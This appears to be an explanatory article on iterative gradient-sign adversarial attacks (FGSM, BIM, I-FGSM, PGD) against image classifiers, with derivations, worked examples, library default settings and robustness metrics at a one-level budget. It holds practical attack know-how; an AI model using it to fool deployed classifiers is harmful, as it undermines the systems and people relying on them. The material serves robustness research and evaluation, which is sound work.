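# Iterative gradient sign attacks (I-FGSM, BIM and PGD) at a budget of 1/255

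## Background: pixels, gradients and the one-step attack

I-FGSM, BIM and PGD are closely related methods for producing adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels them. In all three, the attacker works out how a small change in each pixel value would affect the classifier's error, shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeats. A fixed budget (ε) limits how far any value may end up from its original. All three methods descend from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, and the reasons for the form of its step explain most of what the iterative versions do.

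### Pixel values and their two scales

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, each number is an integer from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a level. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical input size for a classifier, holds 150,528 numbers.

Researchers usually divide integer pixel values by 255 before an image enters a network, so that the values run from 0 to 1. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. A pixel value of 120 becomes about 0.4706. A budget of one level becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039, and allows that pixel to change to 119 (0.4667) or 121 (0.4745). Budgets of 8 and 16 levels become 8/255 (0.031) and 16/255 (0.063).

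Some papers state ε on a 0 to 1 scale and others on a 0 to 255 scale, so a value such as "ε = 2" is ambiguous unless the scale is given. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) always uses the 0 to 255 scale, so its ε = 2 means 2/255. Some networks also rescale their inputs to a range other than 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated FGSM with ε = 0.007 on GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They describe this ε as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, which is one level. On a 0 to 1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two levels.

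### The loss, and its gradient with respect to the image

A classifier takes an image x and returns one score z_i for each class i. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction fits the true label. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, write it as −Σ y_i log p_i, where y_i is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so L = −log p_true. The loss is 0.11 when the true class has a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it has a probability of 0.1. If the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability and the predicted label is correct, so an attacker has to raise the loss to at least log 2 to change the label.

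Training lowers this loss by computing its gradient with respect to the network's weights θ and moving the weights in the opposite direction. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image instead. This gradient, g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), has one entry for each pixel value, and g_i is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel value i rises. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, finds g with about as much computation as a single training step on that image.

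Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two activities into one formula:

min over θ of the average, over images, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training, in which the developer fits the weights to images that an attack has altered.

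### What the attacker may change, wants and knows

The attacks covered here restrict the perturbation δ to an L∞ ball of radius ε. The L∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so the attacker cannot change any individual pixel by more than ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Geometrically, this ball is a box centred on the original image, because each pixel value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. The main alternative, the L2 norm, limits the Euclidean length of δ, so a large change to one pixel value leaves less room to change the rest.

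Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind are artificial and match real threats poorly. They defend them by arguing that a model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, though success under the limit doesn't guarantee success under those conditions.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where an attacker benefits from getting a malicious program classified as benign but may have no interest in the reverse error. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target class instead of the true one and lowers it instead of raising it, which changes a plus sign to a minus in the attack formula.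 Kurakin and colleagues often chose as the target the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, also sorts attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and computes g on the model to be fooled. Often the attacker lacks this access, and the usual alternative, described in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), is to train a substitute model on similar data, compute the attack on the substitute, and give the altered image to the target model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) showed that an attacker can build a substitute by seeing only the labels the target returns. The approach works because images that fool one model often fool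 another that does the same task, even when the two have different architectures or training sets, as *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports. The transfer rate is how often this happens, and at small budgets it can differ greatly from the white-box success rate.

### Deriving the one-step attack

The attacker wants the δ inside the L∞ ball that raises the loss most. A deep network's loss is a complicated function of its input, and nobody can solve this problem exactly for a network of useful size. FGSM replaces the loss with its linear approximation around the original image:

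L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n

L(x) does not depend on δ, so the task is to maximise g·δ subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i. Each δ_i appears in one term of the sum and in one constraint, so the attacker can choose each separately. The term g_iδ_i can be no larger than ε|g_i|. It reaches that value when δ_i = +ε for a positive g_i, and when δ_i = −ε for a negative one. (If g_i is zero the choice makes no difference, and by convention the pixel value stays put.) Together:

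δ = ε·sign(g), with a predicted gain in loss of ε·(|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_n|)

Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania call this steepest descent for the L∞ norm. They add a step in which the attacker clips the result to the valid pixel range, 0 to 255.

This example uses an image of three pixel values, made-up gradients and a budget of one level. The gradients are with respect to pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale, so ε is 1/255.

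| Original value | Gradient g_i | Change | New value | Predicted gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.5 | +1 level | 121 | 0.5/255 = 0.0020 |
| 64 | −2.0 | −1 level | 63 | 2.0/255 = 0.0078 |
| 201 | +0.1 | +1 level | 202 | 0.1/255 = 0.0004 |

The total is 2.6/255, or about 0.0102. If the third value had started at 255, clipping would have cancelled its move and the total would have been 2.5/255.

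The second gradient is twenty times the third, yet both pixel values move by the same amount, because the sign keeps the direction in which each value should go and discards how much each one matters. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, describes this as an assumption of equal attack strength in every input dimension. Equal changes would be wasteful under an L2 limit, where the best δ is proportional to g and uses most of the allowance on the most sensitive values. Under an L∞ limit, each value has its own allowance, and any unused part cannot be transferred to another value. If the attacker instead scaled g until its largest entry just met the budget, the changes would be 0.25, −1 and 0.05 levels. The predicted gain would fall from 2.6/255 to 2.13/255 because the two less sensitive values would leave most of their allowances unused.

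### Why tiny changes add up

A gain of 0.01 is too small to change the label, but real images have far more than three values. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sign perturbation moves the output by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though each input still moves by only ε. If, for illustration, an image has 150,528 pixel values and every gradient entry has magnitude 0.01, changing each value by one level gives a predicted gain of 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. That is enough to raise a loss of 0.11 well into the range where the predicted label is wrong.

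Random noise of the same size barely changes the loss by comparison. If each value goes up or down by one level with equal probability, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical change in loss in the same example is about 0.015. This is consistent with lecture notes from MIT, which report that random noise fools real networks only a small fraction of the time.

The illustration keeps m the same for images of any size, which favours the attacker. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard architectures, before training, the sum of the |g_i| grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Four times as many pixel values would then double the gain rather than quadruple it. For trained networks the evidence is experimental. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the same pictures at resolutions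 from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, and found that the average squared change per pixel value needed for a 90% success rate fell as resolution rose. They measured change by the L2 norm, so their figures do not convert directly into L∞ budgets. Their results also do not establish whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

### Where the linear approximation fails

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change in the box without approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25, a very large budget of about 64 levels, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

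Many deep networks are only piecewise linear. Their scores are linear functions of the input within each of many small regions, and the slope changes at every border. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are still close enough to linear for these changes to matter little, and that this near-linearity is the main reason adversarial examples exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise by tracing the regions along a straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The two ends lay in different regions, and the line crossed significantly more borders than a line in a random direction did. This is a serious objection to linearity as an explanation, but less of a problem for FGSM as a method, which only needs enough of the signs to still be correct at the end of the step.

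Kurakin and colleagues used the one-step attack, aimed at the least likely class, on an ordinarily trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 78.4% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy dropped to 30.8% at 2/255 and 27.2% at 4/255, stayed at 27.2% at 8/255, and then rose to 29.5% at 16/255. Every image allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the best possible attack at 16/255 is at least as strong. The one-step attack got weaker because its single step was evidently too long for the gradient at the starting image to stay accurate. Iterative attacks take several shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

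### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

*RobustBlack* (2024) defines robust accuracy at a budget ε as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing this is generally intractable, so researchers report accuracy against the attacks they ran. The reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a stronger attack might have caused more errors, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

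Attack success rate sounds like the same quantity seen from the other side, and would be if models never erred on clean images. Dong and colleagues divide by all test images when they compute accuracy under attack, but for the success rate of an untargeted attack they count only images that the model classified correctly beforehand. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 clean images right. The attack turns 60 of those 80 into errors, and the 20 that were wrong from the start stay wrong. Robust accuracy is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and not the 80% that subtraction from 100% would suggest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the relation that connects the two:

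robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate), here 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The difference matters when two models have different clean accuracy. If a second model classifies only 60 of 100 clean images correctly, and 20 of those remain correct after the attack, its robust accuracy is also 20%. But the attack succeeded on 40 of 60 images, or 67%, which is a lower success rate than against the first model.

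Conventions also vary. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all test images, which gives the first model a success rate of 60% if only newly wrong images count and 80% if the original errors are included. Dong and colleagues themselves divide by all images when the attack is targeted. A success rate reported without its definition can therefore mislead by 20 percentage points in this example.

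Both measures also depend on ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting robust accuracy as a curve over many budgets. A result at 1/255 is one point on that curve, near ε = 0. Dong and colleagues plotted such curves for 16 models, most of them with defences, and found that the ranking of two defences can change with the budget. The model that is more robust at 8/255 may therefore be less robust at 1/255.

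## The three iterative attacks and how they differ

BIM, I-FGSM and PGD run the same loop of sign steps and clipping. They differ in where they start, how far each pixel value moves per iteration (the step size α), and how many iterations they run.

### The shared update

In pseudocode, x is the original image, T is the number of iterations, and pixel values are on the 0 to 255 scale:

```
x_adv = x                        (PGD: x + uniform random noise between -ε and +ε)
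repeat T times:
    g     = gradient of the loss with respect to the image, at x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(g)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, lowest x - ε, highest x + ε)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, lowest 0, highest 255)
return x_adv
```

Each iteration needs one gradient, so the attack takes about T times as much computation as FGSM. The loop is the same as FGSM when T = 1, α = ε and it starts from the original image.

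The clip function leaves a value alone if it lies between the two limits and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, combine both clips in one formula, where x′ is the value after the step:

min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

At ε = 8, a pixel value that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. One that starts at 250 must stay between 242 and 255, because 255 is the maximum pixel value.

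In optimisation, a projection moves a point that lies outside a permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For the L∞ ball, clipping does exactly this. Suppose the step has produced an image y. The nearest permitted image u is the one that minimises

(u_1 − y_1)² + (u_2 − y_2)² + … + (u_n − y_n)², subject to |u_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i

As in the derivation of FGSM, each u_i appears in one term and one constraint, so the attacker can solve for each pixel value separately. If y_i is within ε of x_i, the best choice is u_i = y_i, which makes the term zero. Otherwise the best choice is whichever of x_i − ε and x_i + ε is closer to y_i. The valid pixel range is also a box, and the intersection of two overlapping boxes is a box, so the two clips together project onto the set of valid images within the budget. Projection onto an L2 ball instead shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor,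 so an excess in one pixel value reduces the changes to all the others.

The following table traces a single pixel value of 100 at ε = 8 with α = 2. The gradient signs are made up.

| Iteration | Gradient sign | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | + | 104 | 104 |
| 3 | + | 106 | 106 |
| 4 | + | 108 | 108 |
| 5 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 6 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 7 | + | 108 | 108 |

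In iteration 5, clipping removes the two excess levels. In iteration 6, the gradient's sign flips, which can happen because all the other pixel values have also changed and the loss may slope differently at the new image. The value drops to 106 in the same iteration.

An attacker who clipped only at the end would compute some of the gradients at images outside the ball, where the slope may differ. Pixel values could also drift far outside the ball. A pixel that had reached 120 would need six steps in the opposite direction to get back to 108.

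### BIM: small steps from the original image

Kurakin and colleagues presented the basic iterative method as a straightforward extension of FGSM. They started from the original image, set the step size α to one level, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, with ε in levels. This gives 1.25ε iterations up to ε = 16 and ε + 4 above that, which means 5 iterations at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 36 at ε = 32.

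This rule is a heuristic. It allows enough iterations for the image to reach the edge of the ball, but few enough to keep the amount of computation manageable. Each step moves a pixel value by one level, so reaching the edge takes at least ε steps, and any further iterations are spare. At ε = 8 there are two spare iterations, enough to make up for one step in the wrong direction, since nine steps up and one step down still add up to eight levels. At ε = 16 and above there are four, enough to make up for two such steps. At small budgets the rule does not always give a whole number (2.5 iterations at ε = 2, for example), so an implementation has to round.

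The same paper includes a targeted version, aimed at the least likely class, with the same α and number of iterations. Kurakin and colleagues added it because many ImageNet classes are similar, so an untargeted attack can succeed by turning one breed of sled dog into another, which they considered an uninteresting mistake. They used both versions again with the same settings in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, later in 2016, and labelled the untargeted one "iter. basic".

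BIM clips after each step to keep the intermediate results within ε of the original, as the 2016 formula and its accompanying text show. Some teaching material wrongly says that BIM lacks this clip and that PGD was invented to add it. In *Lecture 15*, a set of slides for an introductory machine learning course, Zhang (2025) gives the BIM update without a clip, warns that the perturbation grows with each repetition and may exceed ε, and presents PGD's clipping as the solution.

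The slides illustrate the supposed growth with printed images of a washer at distances 4 and 8. But Kurakin and colleagues made their washer images by running an attack with different values of ε, so a larger distance there means a larger budget, not a longer run. Zhang also lists the random start as a difference between the two attacks, which is correct.

A reader who made this error would think a BIM result at 8/255 involved changes of unknown size, and would discount a comparison with PGD that may be fair.

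### I-FGSM: the same update under another name

I-FGSM (iterative FGSM) is a later name for the BIM update. It was in use by 2017, when *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* introduced a momentum variant called MI-FGSM. *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, from the same year, also uses the name I-FGSM. Around the same time, Mądry and colleagues used the name FGSM^k for the same update with k steps.

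Attacks called I-FGSM often use α = ε/T. After t iterations, a pixel value can have moved by at most tε/T, which never exceeds ε, so clipping to the ball has no effect and only the clip to the valid pixel range matters. This is one legitimate reason for a formula to omit the clip to the ball, and it may be the source of the mistaken account of BIM.

The convention has a cost. If a pixel value takes p steps up and m steps down, with p + m = T, and never reaches the limits of the pixel range, its final change is

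(ε/T) × (p − m)

With a step size of ε/T, a pixel value moves the full ε from its original only if the gradient has the same sign in all T iterations. At ε = 8 and T = 10, each step is 0.8 levels, so if one step goes in the opposite direction to the other nine, the value ends 0.8 × (9 − 1) = 6.4 levels from the original. BIM's original settings also give ten iterations at ε = 8, but each step is a full level, so the value can still end 8 levels away despite one opposite step.

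The convention also changes the effect of running more iterations. If α is fixed, doubling T doubles the distance that a pixel value can travel. If α = ε/T, doubling T keeps that distance at ε but halves the step size, so the attacker can correct the direction more often. Comparisons of "10 and 100 iterations" in two papers may therefore test different things.

### PGD: a search for the worst image in the ball

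Mądry and colleagues used almost the same loop for a different purpose. It served as the inner maximisation in their formula for adversarial training, where the aim was to find the image with the highest loss anywhere in the ball. If even that image has a low enough loss, no permitted change can fool the network. This guarantee depends on how closely the attack approximates the maximum, and FGSM^k approximates it better than a single step does.

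Mądry and colleagues described FGSM^k as essentially projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss. Lowering the negative loss raises the loss, which is why an attack that increases the loss has "descent" in its name. The word "gradient" is also imprecise, since the attack uses only the gradient's sign. Mądry and colleagues say they used sign steps because these make the step size simpler to choose. Each iteration moves a pixel value by α, whatever the scale of the gradient, unless the gradient for that pixel value is exactly zero.

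In practice, PGD differs from BIM in its random start. Before computing the first gradient, the attacker adds uniform noise between −ε and +ε to every pixel value, so the search begins at a random point in the ε-ball around the image. The attacker can also use restarts, running the whole attack several times from different random points. An image then counts as robustly classified only if every run fails.

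For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD with 7 steps of 2 levels at ε = 8. Their hardest test used 20 steps with the same budget and step size, and they report that other settings did not lower accuracy significantly further. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, a budget of about 76 levels.

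With a random start, a pixel value may have to move farther. The ball at ε = 8 is 16 levels wide, and a value that starts at one edge may need to reach the other. Seven steps of 2 levels cover only 14 levels, while twenty cover 40. Without a random start, every pixel value begins exactly 8 levels from either edge, so four steps of 2 levels are enough. An attacker who adds a random start without increasing α or T may therefore leave some pixel values short of the edge the gradient moves them toward.

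### What 100,000 starting points showed

The loss can have many local maxima inside the ball, meaning images from which no small change raises the loss further, and a search might stop at a poor one. To see how much this matters in practice, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this on both normally and adversarially trained networks.

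For any one image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They were much lower for adversarially trained networks. In a smaller set of 20 runs per image, the loss levelled off after a few iterations.

The PGD runs found many different altered images that were about equally damaging. The final images were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the expected L2 distance between two random points is about 45ε, compared with 111ε between opposite corners of the ball. The angles between the final images were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle, which confirms that they were separate maxima, but even there it was considerably higher than at a random point in the ball.

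From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist. Their experiments found none in 100,000 attempts per image, which suggests only that such maxima are hard to find with gradients.

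The experiment is weak evidence for the random start, though it is often cited as support. Every run started from a random point, so it doesn't compare PGD with BIM, which starts from the original image. Nearly all the starting points led to nearly the same loss, which if anything suggests that the original image is probably about as good a start as any. The experiment also used only ten images and continued each run until the loss levelled off, whereas a 7-step attack may stop earlier and depend more on where it began.

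Similar final losses can also hide differences that matter. Whether an attack succeeds depends on whether the label changes, and for an image near the decision boundary a slightly higher loss can be enough. Mądry and colleagues report accuracy with and without restarts for their adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3:

| Steps per run | Accuracy with 1 run | Accuracy with 20 runs | Difference |
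|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% | 2.5 points |

Some images evidently survived one run but not all twenty. This is compatible with the concentrated losses, because an attack with restarts keeps the best of its twenty results, and even a small spread in loss is enough to change the outcome for borderline images.

The gain required many more gradient computations. Twenty runs of 40 steps take up to 800 per image, while a single run of 100 steps takes 100 and already lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. These figures are evidence for restarts at a very large budget on one robust network, but they don't show that one random start beats one start from the original image.

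Mądry and colleagues did not use restarts during training. Training goes through each image many times, and the attack starts from a new random point each time, so they saw no benefit in using several starts per pass.

### The three attacks side by side

The table lists the settings for BIM from the 2016 paper, for I-FGSM from the common convention, and for PGD from the CIFAR-10 experiments.

| | BIM | I-FGSM | PGD |
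|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Original image | Original image | Random point in the ball |
| Step size α | 1 level | ε/T | 2 levels at ε = 8 |
| Iterations T | min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) | Chosen by the user | 7 in training, 20 in the hardest test |
| Clipping to the ball | After every step | Has no effect when α = ε/T | After every step |
| Restarts | None (every run would be the same) | None (every run would be the same) | Optional |

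In principle, PGD differs from I-FGSM and BIM only in its random start and its restarts. With the random start turned off and the same α and T, PGD produces the same image as BIM, apart from rounding. Restarting BIM is pointless if the network is deterministic, because BIM itself involves no randomness.

### Library defaults

Most researchers run these attacks from a software library, so the settings that a paper doesn't mention are often the library's defaults. The last column of the table below gives α × T, the furthest a pixel value could move without clipping, as a multiple of ε.

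| Library and attack | Start | Step size α | Iterations T | α × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox, BIM | Original image | 0.2ε | 10 | 2ε |
| Foolbox, PGD | Random | ε/30 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Torchattacks, BIM | Original image | 2/255 at ε = 8/255 | 10 | 2.5ε |
| Torchattacks, PGD | Random | 2/255 at ε = 8/255 | 10 | 2.5ε |
| MindArmour, BIM and PGD | Original image | 0.1 at ε = 0.3 | 5 | 1.67ε |

In the current documentation of Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, BIM and PGD differ in step size, number of iterations and whether they start at a random point, so a difference in their results may not come from the random start. The PGD step is ε × 0.01/0.3, a ratio taken from the values Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST, and the 40 iterations also match their MNIST attack. At ε = 8/255, the step is about 0.27 levels, compared with 2 levels in their CIFAR-10 attack. Forty such steps cover 1.33ε,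 but the ball is 2ε wide. If the gradient always pointed the same way, about a third of the pixel values would start too far from the edge in that direction to reach it.

The meaning of "PGD" has also changed between versions of Foolbox, so the same code can run a different attack depending on which version is installed. In an older version of the documentation, *Gradient-based attacks*, the class called PGD has no random start by default. Without one, according to the documentation, the attack is also known as BIM or FGSM^k. The version with a random start was called RandomPGD. The older classes also searched over values of ε by default and adjusted α in proportion, so the ε that a user entered was only the first value tried. To test a fixed budget, the user had to turn the search off.

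Torchattacks, a library for the PyTorch framework, describes its BIM class as "BIM or iterative-FGSM" and gives BIM and PGD the same default ε, α and T. Only the starting point differs, so the defaults allow a clean comparison. They do not follow the I-FGSM convention of α = ε/T, since α is 2/255 and ε/T would be 0.8/255. They also differ from the 2016 BIM settings, which used steps of one level. Setting the number of steps to 0 applies the 2016 rule for T, rounded down to a whole number, but α remains at 2/255 unless the user changes it too.

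Foolbox sets the default step size as a fraction of the budget ε, while Torchattacks uses a fixed value. This difference is harmless at 8/255, but a Torchattacks user who lowers only the budget to 1/255 keeps a step of 2/255, twice the budget.

CleverHans, another attack library, has a single class for both BIM and PGD. The class implements BIM if the user sets the initial random noise to zero, and otherwise implements PGD as Mądry and colleagues defined it. If a paper names only the CleverHans class, readers can't tell which method was used.

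MindArmour, a security library for Huawei's MindSpore framework, repeats the mistaken account of BIM in its descriptions. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method* calls PGD a variant of BIM that projects the perturbation onto a ball after each iteration, but the BIM class in the same file already clips the perturbation to ε in every iteration. The PGD class starts from the original image and has no option for a random start. With the default L∞ norm, both classes take sign steps and clip to the same ball, so they amount to the same attack.

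Research papers vary in the same way. *Perturbing the Phase* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026), a study of networks that compute with complex numbers, notes that PGD extended BIM with a random start, but calls the random-start version IFGSM to keep its notation consistent. It gives ε/4 as a common step size. I-FGSM is usually defined with no random start and a step of ε/T.

The update formula that Eilers and colleagues print projects each new input onto a ball around the current input instead of the original one. Because α is smaller than ε, this projection would never change anything, so if someone implemented the formula literally, the perturbation could grow past the budget. This is probably a slip in notation, since they state the correct limit, measured from the original input, when they define the problem.

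To reproduce any of these attacks, a reader needs ε with its scale, α, T, the starting point, the number of restarts and the library version, because the attack's name doesn't reliably determine any of them.

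## Why a change of one level is a meaningful test

A successful attack reveals more about the classifier when the budget is small. If the attacker may alter a picture beyond recognition, a wrong label proves very little. At ε = 1/255, no pixel value changes by more than one level, the smallest step an 8-bit file can store, so a wrong label is much stronger evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

### Three options per pixel value

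With a budget of one level, a pixel value in an 8-bit file can drop by one, stay the same or rise by one, except that 0 cannot drop and 255 cannot rise. Attack software can try fractional changes while it runs, but saving the image rounds them to whole levels. A sign step of one level from the original changes every value by one, unless the gradient is exactly zero or the new value would fall outside the range.

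With three options for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, up to 3^150,528 images lie within the budget, a number with about 72,000 digits. An attacker can't try them all, so they need the gradient to choose among them.

A change of at most one level doesn't alter which object an image shows, so a classifier that gets the original right and the modified version wrong has made a mistake. This is more open to dispute at larger budgets. Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM at budgets of up to 128 levels and report that the highest ones essentially destroy the content, so that even people can't recognise it.

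Goodfellow and colleagues made a related argument based on precision. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the pixel range, so it is not rational for a classifier to respond to changes smaller than that. Strictly, this covers only changes of less than one level, because the file does record a change of a full level, but the argument extends reasonably well to that case. A camera that rounds 120.49 down and 120.51 up records a one-level difference where the brightness barely differed, and sensor noise has the same effect. A one-level difference in a single pixel value therefore carries almost no information about the scene.

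The attack relies on a coordinated pattern of changes across thousands of values. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking data, and Goodfellow and colleagues compare the result to "accidental steganography" because a linear model responds to whichever signal lines up best with its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger.

The best-known figure in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" shows this with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence. After one FGSM step at ε = 0.007, which is one level on GoogLeNet's input scale, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same. The caption's phrase "smallest bit" refers only to the size of the change, since a change of one level can flip more than the last binary digit. Going from 127 to 128,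 for example, flips all eight. The panda is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from adversarial examples in general that classifiers of this kind have not learned the concepts behind the labels. They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village that looks sound only on naturally occurring data. A failure under a change of one level supports a narrower conclusion, that the classifier's output depends on detail that carries no meaning for people. The same classifier may still be accurate on every unaltered photograph.

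### Whether people can see the change

A one-level change is normally invisible, but the evidence for this is mostly researchers' own judgement. Kurakin and colleagues kept their later experiments to 16 levels or fewer because people perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* describes a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3 levels, as invisible to people, but cites no experiment with human viewers.

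Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, where they attacked models that answer questions about pictures. They call their changes at 8/255 "small but not invisible", and found them perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images. On LPIPS, a computed measure of how different two pictures look, the changes were comparable to cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it. If most images altered by eight levels pass unnoticed, an alteration an eighth as large should seldom be visible. The eye can still detect a one-level step under favourable conditions. For example, a photograph of a clear sky sometimes shows faint bands where one level gives way to the next.

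The test remains meaningful even if the change is occasionally visible, because someone who notices a faint grain in the panda photograph will still call the animal a panda.

### Why one level can be enough

In a sign perturbation the effects of many tiny changes add up, while in random noise of the same size they mostly cancel. A short calculation gives the size of the difference. Suppose that a score depends linearly on n pixel values, and that the gradient entries follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average absolute value of an entry is then σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. A sign perturbation and a random pattern of +ε and −ε move the score by these amounts:

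sign perturbation: ε × n × 0.80σ

random pattern, typical size: ε × √n × σ

ratio: √(2n/π)

For 150,528 values the ratio is about 310. The example in the first section gave a slightly larger ratio because all its gradient entries had the same magnitude. Since ε cancels out, the ratio is the same at every budget. To move the score as far as a one-level sign perturbation does, a random pattern would have to change each value by about 310 levels, more than the entire pixel range. For a 32 by 32 colour image, with 3,072 values, the ratio is only 44.

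The effect is also spread across many values. Under the same normal distribution, the 10% of values with the steepest gradients contribute only 26% of the total effect, and the steeper half contributes 80%. An attacker who changed only a few sensitive pixels by one level would achieve little.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with either random noise or FGSM changes added, at the very large budget of ε = 0.25, about 64 levels. Training with random changes of exactly ±ε gave almost no protection against FGSM. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained only on unmodified images. Training on FGSM images lowered the error to 17.9%.

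Measurements suggest that random one-level noise is nearly harmless for most models, but not all. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used random one-level changes as a benign baseline and measured how far they shifted a model's probabilities for the next word or word fragment. For three of their four models, the shift was roughly 0.003 to 0.009 nats, a unit for the difference between two probability distributions. For the fourth, Gemma, it exceeded 0.05 nats. A tester who finds that a one-level attack changes a model's output should therefore run random noise as a control before attributing the change to the attack.

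### How the effect depends on image size

The L2 distance between the original and the altered image is √n × ε when all n values move by the full budget ε. At a budget of one level (ε = 1/255), this is 1.52 for a 224 by 224 colour image and 0.22 for a 32 by 32 one. The larger distance is only slightly more than that produced by switching two of the image's 150,528 values from 0 to 255.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* proved that the attacker's gain grows as √n in untrained networks, which is a better guide than the growth in proportion to n that Goodfellow and colleagues expected. The √n growth follows from the starting weights, which developers usually draw at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, to keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer. A typical gradient entry then shrinks as 1/√n, and the sum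 of n such entries grows as √n. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32 by 32 one, so the same budget should move the score about 7 times as far, rather than 49.

The paper also ran experiments on trained networks. It enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. Copying adds no information, yet the sum of the gradient magnitudes grew with √n, and vulnerability to PGD rose with it. The budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of a level. An 8-bit file cannot store so small a change, so the experiment tests the network's sensitivity rather than an attack that someone could save and send. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size, but accuracy on clean images had begun to fall by the time that dependence nearly disappeared.

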